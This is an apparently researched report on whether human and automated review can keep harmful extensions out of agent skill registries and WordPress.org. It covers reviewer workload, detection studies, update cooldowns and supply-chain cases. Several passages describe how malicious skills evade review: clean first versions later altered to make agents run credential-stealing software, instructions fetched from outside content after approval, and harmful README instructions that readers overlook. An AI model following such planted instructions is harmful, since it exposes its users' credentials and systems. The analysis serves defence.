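WordPress asked applicants in 2023 for at least five hours a week, which is a reasonable guess at what an unpaid reviewer can give. At 15 minutes per review, 700 submissions a week would take 175 hours, which would need 35 such volunteers. An established community could probably recruit a team that large.

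An agent registry may have far more to read. Xiong and Zhang's estimates imply that ClawHub gained roughly 350 listings a day between March and June 2026, after removals. A gate that also checked updates would have more to review. Suppose it received 2,000 new or changed skills a day, though ClawHub's actual number could be well above or below that. At 15 minutes each, they would take 500 hours a day, or 3,500 hours a week. That would require 700 volunteers working five hours a week each.

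The number of volunteers rises in direct proportion to review time:

| Time per review | 700 plugins a week | 350 new skills a day | 2,000 skill versions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 41 | 234 |
| 15 minutes | 35 | 123 | 700 |
| 30 minutes | 70 | 245 | 1,400 |
| 1 hour | 140 | 490 | 2,800 |
| 2 hours | 280 | 980 | 5,600 |

The table counts only one reading of each submission. The researchers who labelled skills for Liu, Wang and colleagues took 15 to 30 minutes per skill, so the second and third rows are the most realistic for a new skill. An update could be quicker if the reviewer reads only what has changed, but a second reader would double every number. A second round of review would also double them if it took as long as the first, and the WordPress average is more than four rounds.

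A realistic team of 35 volunteers, each working five hours a week, could spend about four minutes on each of 350 new skills a day. If they had to read 2,000 versions a day, they would have 45 seconds for each, which is enough to read the five-line meeting-notes skill but not a long skill with scripts.

Recruiting enough reviewers would take years at WordPress's pace. Its first round in 2026 produced three reviewers after two months of training. At that rate, with rounds run back to back, adding 35 people would take two years and adding 700 would take almost 40. A registry could train bigger groups, but the experienced reviewers who do the training are also needed to review submissions. WordPress also requires applicants to have technical knowledge, commit significant time every week, and be trustworthy enough for the access they get. More than 40 people had applied by September 2023, so interest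 wasn't the main constraint.

### Whether other registries could copy WordPress

WordPress is good evidence that human review can handle a large rise in volume. Weekly submissions in early September 2026 were about six times the usual 2024 level, yet authors waited little more than a day for a first look, compared with 91 days in 2023. WordPress says that AI tools support its reviewers without replacing them, and that judgement calls, conversations with authors and unusual cases still depend on experienced people.

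The team had several advantages that a volunteer registry for skills might lack. The most important was probably sponsorship, since companies sponsored the people behind nearly all of the plugin reviews in 2025. *Contribute to the Plugins Team!* calls sponsors essential to the team's stability because few people can make the necessary commitment without them. A changing group of volunteers giving five unpaid hours a week wouldn't be equivalent to a sponsored team.

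Reviews also became easier to automate because plugins repeated the same errors. In 2023 the team was correcting the same three or four in more than 95% of plugins. Software can detect such errors, and the team released a tool, Plugin Check, that lets authors find them before submitting. The average number of issues per plugin fell in 2025 even as reviewers found more issues in total. Software can also check a skill's format, compare its name with existing ones and recognise copies. But a skill's instructions have no such standard errors, so software would save reviewers less reading.

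*Automated security review for plugin releases* (2026) acknowledges that WordPress had no consistent review step for updates before 2026, so its reviewers also had less to read. If they had been responsible for every release of every plugin, their workload in spring 2026 would have been much heavier.

With sponsors and good software, a registry could probably keep up with a few hundred new submissions a week, as WordPress has. Unpaid volunteers alone might manage about a hundred. At 15 minutes per submission, the first reading would take five people, though two or three times as many would be sensible to cover returned submissions and absences. ClawHub is growing by about 2,450 listings a week, roughly three and a half times the weekly rate the WordPress team handled in its record month. Volunteers could act as a gate there only if software settled most cases first or the registry accepted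 fewer submissions.

The easiest way for a team to raise its capacity is to spend less time on each submission, and queue figures can't show how much review suffers as a result. WordPress approved 257 plugins in the week before the 20 April report and 651 in the week before the 7 September report, an increase much larger than the rise in submissions. The numbers would look the same whether plugins were better prepared, returned cases were reaching approval after the backlog, or reviewers had begun to read less carefully.

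## How much human reviewers catch

No published experiment seems to measure how often volunteers catch harmful skills. Most of the indirect evidence comes from experiments in which software developers reviewed code with deliberate flaws. In the two experiments that focused most on security, between 3% and 68% of reviewers found a given flaw on first reading, depending on the flaw and on what the researchers had asked them to look for.

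### Planted flaws in code

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each participant's code had one of two security flaws, and the participants didn't know the study was about security. Eighty of them reviewed code with an SQL injection flaw, a textbook mistake that lets an outsider alter a database query, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a dishonest user could exploit, and only 14 (21%) found that flaw.

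The researchers then told everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without saying which, and let them look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven more found the unchecked number, but 60 of the 146 still missed the flaw in the code they were reviewing. Some mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had included that bug to check that people were trying.

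No registry can give its reviewers a warning like that, because nobody knows in advance which submissions are harmful. A registry can ask them to think about security, and Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested the effect of doing so in *Less is More* (2022). They gave 150 people 160 lines of code with two flaws. One copied users' email addresses and passwords into a log file when an error occurred. The other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Of 33 people who received no special instructions, one found the log flaw and seven found the MD5 flaw. Of 41 people asked to focus on security, 19 found the log flaw and 25 found the MD5 flaw.

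| Flaw | Experiment | Found without a security prompt | Found with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 2021 | 65% | 81% |
| Unchecked number | 2021 | 21% | 32% |
| Passwords copied to a log | 2022 | 3% | 46% |
| Outdated password protection | 2022 | 21% | 61% |

The last column mixes two kinds of prompt. In 2021 the same people reviewed the code again after a warning, and the figure includes what they had found the first time. In 2022 a separate group read the code once. The 2022 paper reports an eightfold increase in the chance of finding a vulnerability, but it was the odds that rose eightfold. The share of people who found MD5 roughly tripled, and the 3% for the log flaw represents one person.

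Checklists added little. Two more groups in 2022 received the security instruction plus a checklist, either a general one of 22 items or one of seven items written for this code. The share who found the log flaw stayed at 46% in both groups, while 57% and 68% found MD5, and chance could explain those differences. Most people who missed MD5 despite the instruction said they lacked the knowledge or experience, which a checklist can't supply. Two professional security engineers who tried out the materials beforehand found both flaws, but two people are too few to give a rate.

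The 2021 paper cites an earlier experiment that hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a reviewer who finds many may just be reporting more suspected problems overall.

Reviewers rarely comment on security in everyday code review. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) examined review comments from two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt, and found that 614 of them, fewer than 1%, were about security. That could mean that reviewers overlook security flaws, or that the code has few of them.

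A registry reviewer who knows that the job is partly about security should do better than an unprompted developer, so the right-hand column is the fairer guide. However, the flaws in these experiments imitated honest mistakes. Malicious authors have a reason to hide the harmful part, so reviewers may do worse against them.

### Reading instructions

The closest evidence on skills is a small test with README files, the documents that explain how to install and use a software project. Agents often follow these much as they follow skills. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people at a European university three README files each, with harmful instructions added, and asked them to mark any sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. In 45 readings, nobody identified a harmful instruction as suspicious. In about half of the responses, participants did not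 comment on the instruction, and in 40% they criticised only its grammar or phrasing. In the few others, they expressed vague unease without identifying the cause.

The result of 0 out of 45 comes from only 15 people. Even if one person in six could notice such an instruction, about 6% of groups that size would include nobody who could. Kao and colleagues also framed the task as a check on clarity because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading, and they left security-focused reading for later work. A request to focus on security raised detection of the log flaw from 3% to 46%, so it might make a large difference here too.

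The test does resemble review on a community list, where a maintainer may read a skill mainly to see whether it is useful and well written. It also resembles a user skimming the file before installing it. Neither reader is likely to catch a harmful sentence that looks like normal setup advice.

### Time and length

People who spent longer on the review in the 2022 experiment were more likely to find the log flaw, but the link between review time and finding the MD5 flaw was too weak to be sure of. Slow reviewers may just be more careful people, so a registry can't assume that making everyone take longer would catch more flaws.

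None of these experiments was designed to test the effect of code length, but one gives weak evidence that reviewers miss more in longer programs. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs of 75 to 528 lines containing planted problems, mostly of quality rather than security. Developers working without help found a median of 50% of the problems and took a median of 37 minutes, about twice the upper end of the range for WordPress's quick first reviews. The odds of finding a given problem in a text-handling program of more than 400 lines were about an eighth of those in a maze generator of at most 164 lines. The text program may have been harder for other reasons, but a skill at the recommended limit of 500 lines is closer to it in length than to the maze generator.

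Reviewers work at very different speeds. In *Defying the Odds* (2024), 35 people each reviewed three files of a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. They took 69 minutes on average, with a range from seven minutes to more than six hours. Five left no comments, and 24 left at least one comment that was wrong, unclear or empty. At a registry, each such comment would take up the extension author's time and might start an argument.

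Reviewers also seem to be giving each line less attention than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026 they were leaving only 46% as many comments per thousand lines on those changes, and 36% as many on AI-assisted ones. A project that tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have missed this drop. The paper suggests that attention has declined, but cleaner code could also explain the drop, as could automated reviewers that raise the obvious points first.

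### AI-written code and AI assistance

People look longer at code when they think an AI wrote it, but they may not read it more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled parts. Their eyes moved across the text in much the same steps, which the researchers take to mean that the participants were no more thorough. The experiment didn't measure whether they found more faults.

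Reviewers become stricter when they can see that a change affects security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that people reviewing pull requests from AI agents slowed down, asked more questions and accepted fewer changes when security was at stake. This is encouraging for changes that are clearly related to security, but a malicious skill presented as a note-taking aid wouldn't trigger the same caution.

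People who work alongside an AI assistant often miss what it leaves out. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 coding sessions, only two of which had a participant who caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw immediately that any user could change another user's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there was anything else to worry about, and it named a risk the participant hadn't considered. The participants were writing software, not reviewing submissions to a registry, so they had more than security to think about.

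People can also follow an AI's recommendation despite a warning. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT researchers had altered to recommend MD5. Warnings didn't overcome their reliance on it. In the 2022 review experiment, most people noticed the same weakness once the researchers asked them to focus on security. The tasks differed, but a reviewer who has just read a favourable AI summary may catch less than one who has read nothing.

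Tufano and colleagues tested this kind of influence in code review. Some developers started from a review by GPT-4, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. These developers finished with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone, and took slightly longer. They kept 89% of the AI's points and mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviewers.

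For a further set of reviews, the researchers gave the developers a complete list of the planted problems and presented it as AI-generated. The developers typically reported every problem but saved no time, because they still had to understand and check each one. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its 42% is a poor guide to current tools. The developers' habit of following the list may well persist, and it makes a person who reviews after an AI less likely to catch what the AI missed than a person who reviews independently.

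In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to start from an AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that they caught more problems this way.

### When harmful extensions are rare

Every piece of code in the two security experiments had a flaw, but at a registry perhaps one skill in several hundred is malicious. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

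Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Training doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. Habit may be part of the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how searchers who nearly always answer "nothing there" begin to give that answer sooner, and so may stop looking before they reach the target. A volunteer who has approved 300 harmless skills in a row could easily do the same.

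Reading a skill differs from searching a picture in ways that might weaken the effect. A baggage screener looks for objects with familiar shapes, while a skill reviewer has to follow an argument and ask whether each step makes sense. The reviewer may also spend 15 minutes on a single skill and can reread anything doubtful. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a related distinction between older experiments on attention, in which signals appeared only briefly, and medical images, which stay in view until the expert moves on. Text also stays in view, but radiologists show the effect despite that advantage, and rereading helps only a reviewer who already suspects something.

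*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that drivers miss rare hazards more often than common ones, although it cautions that findings from still images may not apply to driving, where hazards develop in a fraction of a second. The low prevalence effect probably applies to extension reviewers too, at least to some degree. How much it would lower their detection rate is unknown, so the baggage figures should not be applied directly.

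Plugin reviewers find coding errors all day, but the search experiments offer little evidence that this keeps them alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work. Mixing common and rare kinds of target didn't improve detection of the rare ones, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly. The only remedy that worked was a burst of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, between the long stretches where targets were rare, though it also produced more false alarms.

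A registry could copy this by giving reviewers regular practice on known malicious skills and telling them what they missed. The extra false alarms would matter, because when malicious skills are rare, most flagged skills are already harmless. Motivation may also help, as the title of the paper on intrinsic motivation indicates. That could favour volunteers who review because they care about the registry.

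### Adding a second reviewer

A second reader is an obvious way to catch what the first one missed. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of harmful extensions, and their misses are independent, then:

share missed by both = *m* × *m* = *m*²

With *m* at 40%, two reviewers together miss 16% if one reviewer's miss is unrelated to the other's. Such independence is unlikely because some harmful extensions are harder to spot than others, as the 65% and 21% in the 2021 experiment illustrate.

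Suppose half of all harmful skills are easy to catch, and each reviewer misses 10% of those, while the other half are hard to catch, and each reviewer misses 70%. One reviewer would miss 40% of harmful skills overall. Two reviewers working independently would both miss 1% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall.

A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a skill may look less carefully, or not at all, which weakens the second reading further. If half the time the second reviewer accepts the first one's approval without checking, the pair misses 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 28%, even if every skill is equally hard to review.

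| Assumption (invented figures) | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 40% | 16% |
| Some skills harder than others | 40% | 25% |
| Second reviewer defers half the time | 40% | 28% |
| Both of these | 40% | 33% |

In the last row, the registry has up to doubled its reviewing hours and reduced the share it misses only from 40% to 33%.

There is some evidence that people rely on checks by others. Three participants in the 2022 experiment said finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed a separate security assessment would follow. Having searchers work in pairs, one of the seven remedies, didn't help with rare targets. A registry can reduce deference by hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has finished. Shared blind spots are harder to remove, though reviewers with different backgrounds might have fewer in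 common. The one uninstructed person who found the log flaw worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about that mistake.

The 2021 paper cites several studies of real projects that linked more reviewers to better security. It also cites a study of the Chromium browser project, where files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, perhaps because risky code attracts more reviewers. Files were less likely to contain them if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of security fixes, which suggests choosing the second reader for relevant experience. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among the images didn't catch more cancers than having two people screen them.

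Two reviewers also raise more false alarms if either can hold up a submission. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills, independently, the pair flags 9.75%. If 0.95% of a registry's skills are malicious and each reviewer misses 40% of those, precision would fall from about 10% to 8% even in the most favourable row of the table, and someone would have to settle the additional disputes.

### What people do well

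Detection rates for planted flaws don't measure some of a reviewer's most useful work. A reviewer who understands what a meeting-notes skill is for can ask why it requests the user's contacts, even if its code has no errors. The researchers who confirmed malicious skills by hand relied on this kind of judgement, but they worked in better conditions than a volunteer would, because software had already removed most of the harmless skills.

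People may also notice impersonation from details outside the file. Someone who knows a company might wonder why its official skill comes from a new account, or why the description sounds nothing like those of the company's other products. No experiment described here tests how reliably people do this, and impersonation of an unknown developer would be harder to notice than impersonation of a famous brand.

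Reviewers can learn things by talking to authors that they couldn't learn by reading. With the Roku skill that barely disclosed some of the ways it accepted commands, a reviewer could have asked what they were for and requested a clearer description. An honest author can explain or fix the problem, but because a dishonest one can lie, a plausible answer is poor evidence of good intent. The reviewer also still has to check the corrected version.

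WordPress sees AI tools as support for its reviewers, not a replacement. It also counts understanding the security context and dealing with authors who break the directory's rules as work for experienced people. In its June 2026 announcement, WordPress added that having more reviewers freed other members to improve Plugin Check and the internal scanner. Counting reviews alone would miss this contribution to the automated checks.

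This view deserves weight because it comes from people who do the job every day with both kinds of help. But the same announcement was also meant to recruit reviewers, and it included no figure for how many harmful plugins people had caught after the tools missed them. Without that figure, the argument is stronger for keeping people to handle disputes and unusual cases than for relying on them to spot every malicious extension in the queue.

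## Updates that arrive after approval

A reviewer approves one version of an extension, but authors keep changing their extensions after approval. Suppose a reviewer has read and approved the five-line meeting-notes skill. If the fifth line is later rewritten so that the agent also sends the notes to an outside address, the earlier approval doesn't cover the new instruction. It may still save some work, since a reviewer who trusts the old text needs to read only the change. But it is little reason to trust whoever wrote the change. The original author could have submitted a harmless first version just to get listed, or could since have sold the extension or lost control of the account.

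Reading every update by hand would probably take more hours than a volunteer team has. In 2026, WordPress.org instead held every release for a few hours and let software decide which ones to block.

### Pinned versions and content hashes

Version pinning ties a listing or installation to one exact version until someone deliberately chooses another. A version number alone is a weak pin, because an author may be able to put different files under the same number. A content hash, a short string of characters computed from the file, is stronger because changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. If a registry records the hash of the version it checked, the user's software can compute the hash of the download and refuse anything that doesn't match.

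The main package managers for JavaScript, Rust and Go record hashes this way. Agent registries are less consistent. Anthropic's directory checks a specific version and serves it until the next one is published, so installing through it has much the same effect as pinning. The official MCP Registry and the community lists only point to code stored elsewhere, and the links in the lists usually lead to whatever the author's repository contains that day.

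The programs that install skills have similar gaps. Many fetch the current contents of a repository's main branch. A few let the user name an exact commit (a saved change identified by a hash), and fewer record which commit they installed. Some registries compute a hash for each file at publication, but the user's record often holds only a name and version number.

Pinning also keeps users from getting security fixes until they move to a newer version. And a matching hash proves only that the user has the file the registry checked, which may still contain a problem the reviewer missed.

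Neither technique covers content that an extension fetches while it runs. A skill might tell the agent to read a setup guide on a website. The skill's hash covers the guide's address but not its text, so whoever controls the website can rewrite the guide without publishing a new version of the skill, and nothing prompts the registry to review it again. Remote MCP servers have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm AIR tested this weakness in June 2026 with a harmless skill that relied on outside content. AIR changed that content after a public marketplace had accepted the skill, which reportedly reached about 26,000 agents.

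A registry could require authors to put all instructions inside the skill, so that a hash would reveal any later change to them. That would work for a setup guide but not for a weather forecast, which has to be kept current. A language model may also treat fetched data as instructions, so the registry couldn't rely on the author's description of what the data is for.

### How much updates add to the work

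The hours a registry needs for updates depend on how many extensions it already lists. If it lists *L* extensions, each of them changes *u* times a week on average, and reading a change takes *t* hours, then:

weekly hours for updates = *L* × *u* × *t*

ClawHub had about 65,000 listings in June 2026. The update rates below are assumptions, since the surveys of ClawHub don't report how often its skills change.

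| Average update rate | Updates a week | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1,250 | 104 | 313 |
| Once a quarter | 5,000 | 417 | 1,250 |
| Once a month | 15,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 |

At the quarterly rate, ClawHub would have about twice as many updates as new listings. Even at five minutes each, reading them would take more than 80 volunteers working five hours a week. The true rate may be lower, because authors abandon many small projects soon after publishing them.

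Unlike the queue for first reviews, this workload would keep growing even if new submissions leveled off, because each accepted extension can produce updates for years. Koi counted just over 10,700 skills on ClawHub in mid-February. If each had been updated quarterly, there would have been about 820 updates a week. Four months later, the same rate would have produced six times as many.

In June 2026, WordPress.org's directories held more than 78,000 plugins and themes, and developers made over 3,000 commits to the plugin repository in one day, according to the announcement *Protect The Shire* (2026). That is more than the first reviews the plugin team completed in all of May, its record month. Many commits are unfinished work that never becomes a release, so releases are a fairer measure of the review workload. The security company Patchstack counted hundreds a day. At 300 releases a day,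 reading each for five minutes would take 175 hours a week, as long as a first reading of 700 new plugins at 15 minutes each.

After attackers compromised a small number of plugins in June 2024, WordPress paused releases and then temporarily required the team's manual approval for every plugin commit, as *Password reset required for plugin authors* (2024) explains.

A team could instead read only the updates that reach the most people. *Protect The Shire* counts 69 plugins with over a million installations each, and a few reviewers could plausibly read every release of those. But they would have missed the July 2026 backdoor, which was in a plugin with about 20,000 installations.

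### WordPress.org's cooldown

Until June 2026, WordPress.org distributed each plugin update as soon as its developer released it. Theme updates went live in seconds with no person involved, according to *Themes*, a proposal by the WordPress developer dd32 (2026) to hold them back.

WordPress had introduced an optional delay a year earlier. *Changeset 14503* (dd32, 2025) let some plugin authors postpone automatic updates by 24 hours, while users could still install the new version by hand. The delay suited honest authors who were worried about bugs, but it didn't protect users from malicious authors, who would not choose it.

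The cooldown announced on 5 June 2026 applies to every plugin and theme release. *Protect The Shire* describes a tension between updating quickly to stay secure and holding back to stay secure. One of its reasons for holding back is a recent case in which the owner of several good plugins unknowingly sold them to a malicious buyer. According to VPNCentral's *Trusted WordPress plugins carried a hidden backdoor for months*, the harmful code in those plugins lay unused for about eight months before anyone activated it. A day's delay wouldn't have helped if everyone had only waited for signs of harm, so the cooldown is useful mainly because it gives a person or program time to read the change.

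WordPress first set the cooldown at up to 24 hours and later cut it to six. Rafaela (2026), in *Protect The Shire solves one problem, but risks making another worse*, measured the actual delays for Patchstack and found that the typical wait fell from over 24 hours to under seven on 16 July. WordPress expects the wait could eventually fall to minutes.

During the cooldown, several AI models and Jetpack Scan, a malware scanner, analyse the changes since the previous release. The system compares their results and lists findings, each with a risk score. If the highest score is below a set threshold, the release goes out when the cooldown ends. Otherwise, the system blocks the release as soon as the analysis finishes and emails everyone who can change the plugin's code, naming the file and line behind each finding.

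Blocking affects only that release. Websites keep the version they have, and the plugin's page stays up. The author can publish a corrected release, which goes through the same analysis, or reply to the email and argue that the finding is wrong. The score measures risk, not intent, so an accidental flaw can score as high as deliberate malware. The team can therefore block a release without accusing its author of malice or having to judge intent, which is one of the hardest judgements in extension review.

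Appeals still go to people. WordPress tells authors that publishing a fixed release is almost always faster than waiting for the team to consider an appeal. That advice is useful if the finding is right, but an author whose code was fine has to wait for a busy team or rewrite something that wasn't broken. WordPress describes false positives as low but not zero, and gives no rate. If the system wrongly blocked 1% of 300 harmless releases a day (both figures assumed), about 21 authors a week would have grounds to appeal, and the team could probably handle that many.

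### The backdoor of 28 July 2026

The best-documented test of the cooldown came less than two months after it started. Someone added a backdoor to a release of Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, a plugin for showing videos on a website. The backdoor would have given an attacker full control of any site running that release. The WordPress security company Wordfence (2026) thinks the attacker probably gained access to the developer's account.

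According to Wordfence's timeline, the backdoor went in at 08:42 US Eastern time. Wordfence's AI agent found it at 10:33, and by 10:43 the company had confirmed that the backdoor worked and told WordPress's plugin team. The team closed the plugin to downloads at 11:09, 26 minutes after the warning and almost two and a half hours after the attack began. A six-hour cooldown would have held the release until at least about 14:42.

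WordPress's own automated review had also detected the backdoor and given it a high score, but at that time a high score did not stop a release. The cooldown and the analysis were in place, but a person still had to act on the result. The WordPress team calls this the missing piece in *Automated security review for plugin releases*. In September, the team launched automatic blocking, so stopping a release no longer depended on a team member being available.

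The attack happened on a weekday morning in the United States, another company noticed it, and the team answered quickly. If nobody had seen the score or the warning for six hours, the release would have gone out even though software had already flagged it. The shorter cooldown had made this more likely, because six hours can pass during one night's sleep, while a 24-hour delay gives reviewers in any time zone a chance to look.

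The cooldown kept WordPress.org from offering the compromised release to websites as an update. It didn't protect people who downloaded the release directly or got it through another service, and Wordfence advised users to remove the plugin. The plugin's author objected in the comments that this advice was harmful to the author and unnecessary, since the backdoor had never reached users through normal updates. Wordfence replied that this was its standard recommendation for backdoored plugins, because some site owners might have installed the release another way.

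The harmful release existed for almost two and a half hours before the WordPress team closed the plugin, and under the old system websites could have received it during that time. Rafaela cautions that nobody can prove the delay made the difference, because WordPress might just have closed the plugin quickly, but that seems too cautious about this incident. Rafaela's stronger point is that this is a single case, which doesn't show how often the automated review catches a harmful release. WordPress hasn't published a detection rate.

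People did very little of the searching in this case. Two separate automated systems found the backdoor, Wordfence's staff checked one finding, and the plugin team closed the plugin.

### Security fixes have to wait too

A cooldown also delays good updates, including fixes for known flaws. WordPress contributors raised this objection in 2025 while discussing the optional delay, and one warned that another 24 hours would help attackers exploit sites that hadn't received the fix. In *Phased releases and roll-outs of plugins*, azaozz replied that plugin authors would choose the delay separately for each release, which they couldn't do if the cooldown applied to everyone.

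According to Rafaela's data, over 17 days in July 2026 the cooldown held back 81 releases that fixed publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, almost five a day. The releases were for 79 plugins with about 9.9 million installations in total. Thirty of the flaws had a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, and nine of those scored at least 9. The fixes waited as long as routine releases did, typically 24.4 hours before 16 July and 6.8 hours afterwards.

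During the wait, the fix can be public without site owners knowing about it. The page for AcyMailing, an email plugin, already showed the version that fixed a serious flaw, but WordPress.org's update service was still offering the vulnerable one. An owner who checked the dashboard would have thought the plugin was current. An attacker could compare the two versions to find the flaw. Patchstack reports a median of five hours to mass exploitation for heavily exploited vulnerabilities, and in July it saw attacks on a flaw in WordPress itself 90 minutes after the patched version came out. Most vulnerabilities are never exploited that heavily, but a delay of nearly seven hours is too long for those that are.

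Patchstack sells protection for websites with unpatched plugins, and Rafaela's article ends by offering it to hosting companies. The data are still more informative than anything WordPress has published about the delays. Rafaela acknowledges their limits and reports that Patchstack looked for attacks on these flaws during the waiting periods and found none.

A delayed fix does much less expected harm per installation than a backdoored release, so the 20,000 installations protected in July can't be compared directly with the 9.9 million left waiting, as Rafaela does in calling the first number a rounding error. Every site that installed the backdoored release would have been open to the attacker at once. A delayed fix harms a site only if the site runs the vulnerable version, would have updated within those few hours, and is attacked before the cooldown ends. Many owners take much longer than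 a day to update anyway. With five such fixes a day, though, the harm could add up.

WordPress developers planned for urgent fixes. In the proposal for themes, which follows the same design as the plugin cooldown, dd32 describes a control that lets a reviewer release an update within seconds and log the reason. Authors with urgent fixes are supposed to email the team. If the plugin team has the same control, it doesn't seem to use it often, because Patchstack found no difference in waiting times. The control also depends on a person being available, which is the weakness that WordPress removed from blocking in September.

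Rafaela suggests exempting confirmed security fixes or reviewing them faster. Faster review is safer, because an attacker could also describe a harmful release as an urgent fix. Software could analyse each fix and release it as soon as it received a low risk score. The analysis could still miss something that outsiders would have found with more time. Wordfence took almost two hours to find the July backdoor, so with a one-hour cooldown, only WordPress's own system could have caught it before release.

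Whoever controls the delay also controls what millions of sites receive. In September 2024, WordPress.org cut off the hosting company WP Engine, whose customers then had to update by hand or wait for a replacement service. Robertson (2026), in *What could site owners do when WordPress.org cut off updates?*, accepts that a security hold can stop a dangerous release, but argues that owners need to know which version they are being offered and who can review a decision. Robertson discloses working for a competing host and helping to steer a project for distributing WordPress packages by other routes.

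### Skills that turned harmful after listing

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a case on skills.sh, an agent registry run by the cloud company Vercel. A group of skills there imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical publisher name. When installations first appeared on 5 July 2026, the skill files were unchanged copies of the real ones. On 11 July, the publisher of the copies added instructions that led agents to run software that steals passwords and other credentials.

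The six skills stayed listed after they became harmful. On the day they changed, one ranked eighth on the registry's list of trending skills, and together they showed 46,600 installations. They kept trending through July. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August, and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of its report. By then the installation counters had passed 1.7 million in total. The counters don't identify separate users, and one person could install several of the skills, so the total doesn't show how many victims there were.

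The first version contained no harmful instructions, so a gate that checked only that version would have found none. A careful reviewer might still have rejected the skills on 5 July because they copied a known project, Paperclip, under a lookalike name. This is one of the stronger arguments for human review of new listings, though a reviewer who had never heard of Paperclip could easily have missed the imitation.

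A cooldown would have helped only if a person or tool had checked the changes during it. The harmful text was public for three weeks before Zenity found it, so a six-hour or 24-hour delay alone would have achieved almost nothing. In July, the same attacker published two harmful packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Security researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one, so a six-hour cooldown there could have stopped both before anyone installed them.

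ClawHub and Obsidian check every version automatically. On most skill registries, however, a new version becomes available as soon as its author publishes it, so the first people to test it are those who install it.

Removing a listing doesn't undo earlier installations either. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that anyone who had installed one of the fake Paperclip skills stayed at risk until they deleted it themselves. Zenity warns that copies may also remain in other repositories and on sites that aggregate skills.

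## When trusted contributors are impersonated, pressured or compromised

An attacker who joins a review team, or steals the account of someone already on it, can approve a harmful extension without hiding anything from a reviewer. Attackers have used both methods against open-source software. One posed as a helpful volunteer at XZ Utils for more than two years. In 2025 and 2026, others took over maintainers' accounts and used them to publish harmful releases.

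None of these cases involved a reviewer at an agent registry, so they are evidence about volunteer projects in general. OpenClaw's experience is more relevant, though it concerns changes to the agent's own code, not extensions.

### How strangers become maintainers

Most open-source projects promote people for their work. A maintainer reads each of a newcomer's changes before accepting it. After enough good changes, the maintainer may let the newcomer review and accept other people's work, and later publish releases. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, describe the usual model as an onion, with users in the outer layers and core developers in the middle. Each step inward removes a check. A contributor needs a maintainer's approval, a maintainer can often accept their own changes, and someone with release rights can send software to every user.

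Projects often don't know who their contributors are. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies, where some participants compared this with buying commercial software. A buyer knows the vendor but can't see how the product was made. With open source, anyone can inspect the work, but they may know the person who did it only by username and reputation.

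A shortage of maintainers speeds up promotion. A maintainer who can't keep up alone has a strong reason to accept the first capable person who offers help, and may have no colleague to ask for a second opinion. Promotion can be informal even for very widely used software. In *We Got Lucky*, Josh Junon told Eriksen that he was invited to help maintain chalk, a tool for colouring text, after contributing fixes, and that he inherited another package, debug, from earlier maintainers. Junon was honest, but a dishonest contributor could have been promoted the same way.

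### The XZ Utils takeover

XZ Utils is compression software that many Linux systems include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it alone and unpaid. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and project records to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | Event | Time since Tan's first change |
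|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Collin accepts a change from Tan | 3 months |
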